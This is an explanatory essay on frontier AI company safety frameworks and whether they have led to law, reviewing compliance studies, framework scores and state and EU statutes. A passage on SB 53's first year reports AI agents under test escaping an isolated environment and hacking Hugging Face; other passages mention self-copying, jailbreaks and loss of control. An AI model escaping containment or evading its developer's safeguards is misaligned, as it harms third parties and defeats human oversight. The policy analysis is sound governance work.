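# Do Company Safety Frameworks for Frontier AI Lead to Law or Replace It?

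## What are company safety frameworks, and why were they expected to lead to law?

A company safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its frontier models for severe dangers, and what protections it will apply if the tests find them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The dangers include help with making a biological weapon and automated attacks on critical infrastructure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other developers had followed by December 2025. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

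No law required companies to write the early frameworks, but many of the people who promoted them expected law to follow. Some gave this as a main reason for having frameworks. Others suspect that a company's promise gives legislators a reason not to act. The dispute goes back to three sets of promises that companies made between July 2023 and May 2024.

### From the White House to Seoul

On July 21, 2023, the US government announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would have staff and outsiders attack their models (red-teaming) to find dangers involving weapons, hacking and models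 copying themselves. They would share information about risks with governments and each other. They would guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, prioritize research on harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

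These promises covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. Companies agreed to look for dangers and report on them, but none of the eight promises specified a test result that would oblige a company to hold a model back.

The White House presented the deal as a stopgap. The deal's text calls the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations and says the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments an "important bridge to government action." Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the July deal but wrote in a CNAS comment (2023) that it "must lead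 towards future binding regulations."

Two months after the first White House announcement, Anthropic filled the gap by tying test results to consequences. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on September 19, 2023. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms, with stricter requirements at each higher level.

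Holden Karnofsky quotes the terms of the policy's third level in a piece he wrote a year later for the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank. A model reaches this level if it substantially increases the risk of deliberate catastrophe, and biological weapons are the first area of testing. Anthropic must then have strong measures against misuse, and security good enough that non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights and even a state could do so only at significant expense. If Anthropic becomes able to build bigger models before it can meet these requirements, it must pause training or delay release. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company wrote that it had adopted the policy unilaterally and would like every frontier developer to do something similar.

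The RSP also addressed the risk that a model in training could cross a danger line between two tests. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in "effective compute," roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It aimed to set a warning line at one-sixth of the danger line. A model just below the warning line at one test could then grow at most fourfold before the next, reaching at most two-thirds of the danger line. The scheme depends on capability rising predictably with compute and on the tests measuring the right thing.

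The idea became international at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, when sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Four more joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

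Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, companies were to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They were also to explain how they chose those thresholds, check how close their models were to them, and describe how they would keep risks below them. If no protections could do so, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all." This is a strong promise on paper, and the White House commitments contained nothing like it. But each company sets its own thresholds. Companies are expected to seek advice from "trusted actors," including home governments "as appropriate," but the commitments give none of them a veto.

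Several well-known researchers connected the Seoul commitments to law on the day they were announced. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, thought they helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation." Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, saw them as a significant step toward effective regulation. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, was more guarded and said the commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures." All three statements come from a government press release, which was unlikely to include critics, but they show what supporters hoped for at the time.

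### What a framework contains

The fullest description of company safety frameworks is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It compares twelve frameworks and finds nine recurring parts.

| Part | What the company sets out | Frameworks that have it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for new protections | 9 |
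| Model weight security | Measures against theft of the weights | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will not release a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How testers will bring out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
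| Accountability | Who decides, who checks, and what the public learns | 12 |
| Updates | How and when it will revise the framework | 12 |

METR calls the report "descriptive, not prescriptive" and does not grade the companies. It also notes on its index of published frameworks that listing a document is not an endorsement. METR is not an outsider, however, as it says it introduced the concept in 2023. Its counts show which subjects a framework addresses, but not how much the wording requires.

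OpenAI's framework ties capability thresholds to commitments. A model crosses the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then promises safeguards before release and appropriate security during development. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI requires protections during development too, whether or not it plans a release. It promises to halt further development until it has specified protections that meet the Critical standard.

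Every step in this chain depends on the evaluations. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the finished product may measure its refusals rather than its underlying ability. Seven of the frameworks therefore commit companies to full elicitation, in which testers use versions of the model that rarely refuse, give them tools, and write the best prompts they can. OpenAI treats even the result of such a test as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

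Securing a model's weights matters because the other safeguards fail once someone steals them. Google DeepMind uses a scale of security levels from the research organization RAND. For its first biological and chemical threshold, Google DeepMind recommends level 2, which is meant to stop most opportunistic professionals. For a model that could automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, it recommends level 4, which is meant to stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers, but says the whole field must adopt that level together.

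Some entries in METR's table have a much weaker basis. METR counts xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. xAI requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. An outsider could at least check these numbers, which is more than most frameworks offer, but they may not correspond to any particular level of danger.

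Accountability varies just as widely. In the version METR examined, Anthropic appoints a Responsible Scaling Officer, gives staff an anonymous way to report breaches, and promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Every company can rewrite its own framework, and METR's index lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026.

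### The case for promises that become rules

Karnofsky gave the fullest account of how such documents could become law in his Carnegie paper of September 2024. He discloses in a note that he had worked with METR to define these policies and make the public case for them. He calls the central idea an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not. A company can adopt this commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it.

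Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and even fewer also want to use them. Anyone with access to the model would no longer need that expertise. Karnofsky therefore sets a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, at the point where the model can guide a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise well enough that an attempt at a catastrophic weapon has a substantial chance of success. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent.

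Under the "then" part, the developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that the threshold is near.

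The ideal test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon would give novices the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group working without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty or, most often, questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly on the easier questions is unlikely to manage the real task. A good score shows only that the developer needs to look more closely, since the model may have memorized similar problems.

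Karnofsky claims two main benefits for such commitments. They serve as a prototype for regulation, because companies learn by trial which tests and protections are workable, and a consensus can form around those. They also help companies plan, because a company that expects a model to reach the threshold in a certain number of years knows what security and safeguards it must have by then and can hire accordingly.

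Karnofsky also thought if-then commitments could win agreement without settling the dispute that had blocked it, over when or whether dangerous models will arrive. People who expect such models soon can support a commitment because they expect it to bring protections soon. People who think the models are decades away, or will never come, can support it because they expect it to require little beyond the tests. He admits that people who think the danger is both huge and imminent may find no version cautious enough.

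The paper assumed there would be time for trial and error. Karnofsky judged that even the best models of 2024 were not close to the tripwire. Five months later, OpenAI reported that one of its systems, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a warning METR quotes in *Common Elements*.

Karnofsky's example timeline has three stages. For one or two years, more companies publish voluntary commitments and learn what works, while government AI safety institutes advise on where to set the thresholds. Starting in one to two years, the emphasis moves to formal industry standards and outside audits of whether companies keep their commitments. Once practices are mature enough for formal standards, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now," policymakers can write regulations based on the commitments that have proved practical. Counting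 from September 2024, the earliest such rules would come in about the autumn of 2026. Until then, Karnofsky wanted governments to encourage companies to write their own commitments, and thought it too early to prescribe particular ones. California moved sooner, with a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish frameworks.

The timeline explains why rules would become easier to write. It explains less well why legislators would pass them, or why companies used to their own frameworks would accept something stricter. Karnofsky wrote that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, because they shouldn't be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and because falling costs would bring in developers who had made no commitments. He thought companies needed stricter regulation "than how they would regulate themselves," and that international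 coordination would likely be needed as well.

Competition also led Karnofsky to propose an exception, because if only careful companies stop, careless ones end up with the most capable models. Early commitments could therefore let a company drop its promise if a developer that does not follow a similar one is close to building something more capable. METR had drafted a demanding version of this clause, under which the company would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk. It would then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its development was no longer safe, and work with governments on limits for every developer, including itself. Even in that form, the clause makes one company's promise depend on what its rivals do. Karnofsky hoped that the situation was not imminent, since the few developers likely to build the next generation of models had all shown interest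 in if-then commitments. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped refine and promote the idea of responsible scaling policies, argued in 2023 that they were no substitute for regulation. His reasons were that not every developer would adopt one, nobody would oversee them adequately, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He thought that very good policies, well implemented, might cut the risk of catastrophe about tenfold, but that private companies would still be running a risk the public should not accept. He wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

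Christiano nonetheless expected the policies to help. They would show lawmakers what companies already do, build up the procedures that many kinds of regulation need, and make it respectable to say that safe development can require serious precautions. He had mostly seen people propose voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action. He said he was no expert on the politics and was relying partly on his impression of what people with more policy experience believed. He also said he would have had "significant reservations" about the policies if he had thought they would make regulation harder.

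## Have companies kept their promises, and how much do the frameworks commit them to?

Karnofsky's case for voluntary promises depends on companies carrying them out, because regulators learn nothing about what works from a promise nobody tries to keep. Outsiders have trouble checking whether companies keep their promises, because companies publish only some of what they do and many promises are worded so loosely that almost any action could count as keeping them.

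### The White House commitments

The most thorough check on the 2023 White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined the original fifteen in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For the promise to guard unreleased model weights, for example, they checked whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. Each company's score is the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied, based only on what it had published by December 31, 2024.

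The companies' average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). IBM scored 53 percent, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, and Cohere 43. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37, and Apple scored 13. The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments.

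Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic described a program against insider threats. The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the average could not exceed 21 percent with eleven companies at zero and none above two-thirds.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate published evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without publishing evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security has some reason not to describe it. Several companies with a zero for weight security develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. The study therefore measures disclosure, and on security it probably understates what companies do.

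Other scoring choices raised the scores. Companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, which helped raise that commitment's average to 92 percent. All sixteen companies got a point for having a forum to share information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, although the researchers were not sure that members shared information about risks there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The overall average reflects what careful outsiders could confirm seventeen months after the first companies signed, which was only about half of what they looked for. The share of promises that companies actually kept could differ.

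Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rates AI companies, said that most of them technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly, according to Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Google, Microsoft and Meta had the promised reward programs for outsiders who find flaws, but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI's program excluded all problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments name that test. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

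### Who published a framework after Seoul

The central Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025, is easier to check. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks in a framework, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

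That is the latest count of all twenty. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, the evidence cutoff for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

A company can also publish a framework without fully following it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) assessed how far five leading developers had put their frameworks into practice. It rated two as having substantially done so, one as in progress and two as unclear. The two highest ratings were based on the companies' own survey answers.

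### How much the frameworks require

METR counted the subjects that companies' frameworks cover, and SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has examined how firmly the frameworks commit the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

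The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company finds risks, how it measures them against a limit, how it reduces them, and who makes and checks the decisions. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered most. A bare mention of a practice earns 10 percent on a criterion, a partial treatment 25 percent, and a thorough one 75 percent or more. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will." The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so a company can see the basis for any score it disputes.

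| Company | Finding risks | Measuring risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 22 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
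| Nvidia | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |

The ranking at the top is less certain than the table suggests. SaferAI's discussion section gives different governance scores for several companies, including 39 percent for OpenAI and 42 percent for G42. Since the four groups count equally, OpenAI's higher score there would put it level with Anthropic overall. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company in third place. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. After SaferAI had finished scoring, Anthropic replaced that version with 3.0, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates the change to February 24, 2026.

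More fundamentally, the scores are based on what a company writes down, and it may do more or less than that. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually summarizes them. The scores also depend much more on whether a company describes a process than on whether the process is any good. A company can earn points for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

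Given those limits, the detailed findings are more useful than the ranking. Stelling and colleagues looked for companies to state how much risk they would accept as a probability of a given size of harm, such as less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company offers anything like this. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what chance of it would be acceptable. xAI sets a much lower threshold for misuse, at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, and has no equivalent for loss of control. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define any of those words.

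Most capability thresholds are equally vague. Eight of the twelve companies score 10 percent or less for quantifying them, and rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift." OpenAI has a more precise threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It is met when AI produces an improvement equal to a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check whether this had happened.

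The frameworks also deal mostly with dangers the companies have already listed. Eight companies score zero on looking for new kinds of risk, and the other four score 10 percent. OpenAI included a dedicated workstream for this in an early version of its framework but later dropped it. Protections against a model escaping human control are also weak, with a median score of 6 percent, because companies mostly describe research they hope to do.

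Companies' discretion is most obvious in their promises to stop development. Most frameworks set conditions for stopping, but no company scores above 50 percent for the strength of these commitments, and eight of the twelve score 25 percent or less. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system." Meta clearly commits to stopping, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That promise might never apply to a model that adds nothing to what a rival's model already makes possible.

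OpenAI, and Anthropic in version 2.2, also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, an escape clause like the one Karnofsky proposed. SaferAI points out that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. But the Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both points seem partly right, which is a reason to doubt that companies can fix the problem by revising their frameworks individually.

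Few companies describe anyone with the independence to overrule a commercial decision. Only Anthropic documents a dedicated executive for the job, and seven companies score zero on internal audit. OpenAI and Naver are unusual in giving the board, or a board committee, a clear role in safety decisions. G42 promises annual outside audits of its compliance. Anthropic's outside review did not cover whether its procedures worked. All twelve companies score zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A company could therefore commission an outside test and suppress an unwelcome result without breaking any promise in its framework.

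### Is aviation a fair comparison?

Stelling and colleagues hold AI companies to the standard of industries such as aviation, which built up its safety practices over decades of accidents. Frontier AI is a young field, and they say the low scores may be natural at this stage. They call their criteria "an aspirational benchmark" and chose them because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They add that AI developers may not be able to learn from accidents as airlines did, since some of the possible harms could be irreversible.

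They also compare the companies with one another, which avoids the problem. They calculate the score a company would get by taking the best-scoring text on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks, and call this the "peer ceiling." Suppose there were only two criteria, audits and testing, with equal weight. Company A scores 90 percent on audits and 10 percent on testing, averaging 50 percent. Company B scores 10 percent on audits and 50 percent on testing, averaging 30 percent. A company that copied A's text on audits and B's on testing would average 70 percent, higher than either.

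The peer ceiling across the real frameworks is 51 percent, almost three times the median. So even setting aside the comparison with aviation, most companies are well behind what others in their industry have already put in writing.

The ceiling varies widely by subject. In governance, it is 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. Companies could copy much of what they lack from banks or nuclear operators, which have long had risk committees and internal auditors. For measuring risks against a limit, the ceiling is only 28 percent and the median is 17 percent. The defense that the field is young is much more convincing here, because good methods may not exist yet.

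The ceiling probably somewhat overstates how easily companies could improve. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score comes from a company outside the five that SaferAI treats as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). An ambitious promise is easier to make when a company's models are unlikely to trigger it soon.

### How xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their texts

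Two companies revised their frameworks while the SaferAI researchers were working, which let them compare the versions. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, in August, said only that xAI "may" give qualified outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to "may notify," and removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released between the two versions, exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. A promise is of little use if the company can delete it once a model exceeds the threshold, though the timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds for that reason.

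Google DeepMind made its framework less specific in version 3.0 than in version 2.0. One threshold had covered AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates." The company had said it "will" update a model's safety case (its structured argument that the model is safe enough) through further testing. It now says it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function," and allowed itself to weigh the risk its model adds relative to competitors' when deciding on a release. But it also extended the framework to cover manipulation and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

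Stelling and colleagues are cautious about inferring motives, because a company may find that an early promise was badly designed, or may tighten its internal practice while simplifying the public text. Neither company published a record of changes with reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether a change fixed a flaw or weakened a commitment. Anthropic did explain its changes at length when it released version 3.0 of its framework, so critics could at least dispute its reasons.

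A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, had similar results. Its expert panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D, and found that all of these companies except xAI had weakened earlier promises to pause. The two assessments are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence.

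### What a lawmaker could copy or enforce

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current texts are better suited to helping companies learn to manage risk than to helping outsiders hold them to account. Karnofsky might not object, since he wanted companies to start by experimenting. But the weaknesses matter more now that legislators have begun to build on these texts.

A lawmaker who copied a typical framework into a statute would copy its gaps too, so it would be better to take the strongest passage on each subject from across the frameworks. G42 has committed in writing to annual outside audits. Naver says it will test its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Anthropic promised protection from retaliation to staff who report breaches. Companies would struggle to argue that such rules are unworkable when a competitor has volunteered to follow them,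 although a lawmaker should first check whether the competitor has done so.

On acceptable risk, lawmakers can copy much less from companies' voluntary frameworks. They would have to set a limit themselves or give the task to a regulator, without the tested examples that the frameworks were supposed to provide.

Enforcing the companies' own commitments is harder. California can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, but a company whose framework says it "may" bring in outside testers does not break it by leaving them out. Fines could push companies to keep their promises, as SaferAI hopes, but they could also push companies to promise less, because firm commitments create far more legal exposure than vague ones. A law that sets minimum contents for a framework would reduce that incentive, and requiring companies to explain each revision would make backsliding easier to see.

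The wording of commitments would still cause disputes. In the White House study, two researchers independently scored every company, and even with 30 narrow questions they initially disagreed on 117 of 480 judgments, partly because the commitments were ambiguous. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance, that they fit the companies that sign them, and that each company publicly report, six months after signing, what it has done. The reporting matters most for enforcement, because without it a regulator with no power to demand records could not tell whether a company had complied. The researchers had the same problem when companies disclosed nothing, and had to score those cases as zero.

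## Which parts of the frameworks have become law?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, California's SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

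### How SB 53 makes a company's promises binding

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers," which also have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts only three models above the computing threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That count uses public estimates from May 2026, and the true number is probably higher because developers often keep their training figures secret.

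A large developer must publish a framework every year. It must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, who is responsible for that work, how the company protects its systems, and how its practices compare with national and international standards. The framework must also cover models used only internally. Companies may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published.

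The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, or escape their developers' control.

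A company must follow the framework it publishes. The state's attorney general can sue over violations, including breaches of that framework, and seek up to $1 million for each, depending on severity. A company that skips outside testing risks a fine only if its framework promised that testing. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

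Other duties do not depend on what a company chose to promise. Before releasing a frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a report with basic details of the model, such as its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers also may not retaliate against staff who report catastrophic risks.

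### The law's first year

In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said this was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance." Critics can now use a company's rating of its own model to argue that it broke the law, so companies have a new reason to be careful about what their frameworks say.

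A more serious test came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is probably because the law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes injury or major property damage. However, a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards can also count as a reportable incident, so it is not obvious from the Future of Privacy Forum's summary why the attack was excluded.

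California sued OpenAI anyway on November 16, but the caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The attorney general alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

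No court has yet ruled on these claims. If the state wins, companies could face legal consequences for misleading safety promises even where SB 53 does not apply. No fine under SB 53 had been made public by mid-November.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The other texts have much in common with SB 53 but differ on deadlines and outside checks.

| Text | Status | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside checks |
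|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Optional, but companies must disclose whether they used them |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Optional, with similar disclosure |
| S.B. 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Annual independent audit |
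| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Required, with exceptions |

New York's amended law covers almost the same companies and risks as California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* sets out the remaining differences. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat violation, and large developers must disclose their ownership to the state's Department of Financial Services. The department can also write rules, including new reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the law's definitions. Unlike SB 53, the amended RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers.

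Illinois went further on checking by requiring annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, S.B. 315, on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Auditors also have legal duties, and CSIS notes that they could face penalties for failing to meet them. CSIS worries that this could discourage independent researchers, who now do much of the outside testing.

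The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and secure their systems. The Act states these duties broadly, so the Code of Practice gives the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code requires outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

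The EU also covers more models and more kinds of harm. Its main threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and its AI Office can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. The Code covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as the catastrophic risks that the state laws address.

### What lawmakers copied and what they left out

CSIS compared nine texts in an analysis that runs through June 2026. Six are state bills: SB 53, the RAISE Act, S.B. 315, a Michigan bill, a Massachusetts bill, and S.B. 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's proposal for transparency legislation.

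All nine require a developer to have a safety framework, publish it (sometimes with redactions), assess the risks of its models, and take measures to reduce those risks. Most also require developers to protect model weights. CSIS finds that modest bills that mirror industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

SB 1047 was the most demanding. Before training a model, developers would have needed protections in place, including the ability to shut it down completely. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Fines could have reached 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Because the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, the maximum first fine would have been at least $10 million, ten times SB 53's limit.

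None of the newer state bills requires a shutdown capability. Legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before final passage, and they removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the tech industry. Illinois requires audits in a law that otherwise resembles California's.

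The most important commitment missing from the laws is the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, which the Seoul commitments and most company frameworks include. The original RAISE Act would have made a version of this promise law by barring the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such ban, and SB 53 never had one. A company that discovers a dangerous ability may therefore have to disclose its assessment but still be free to release the model, unless its own framework commits it to holding the model back.

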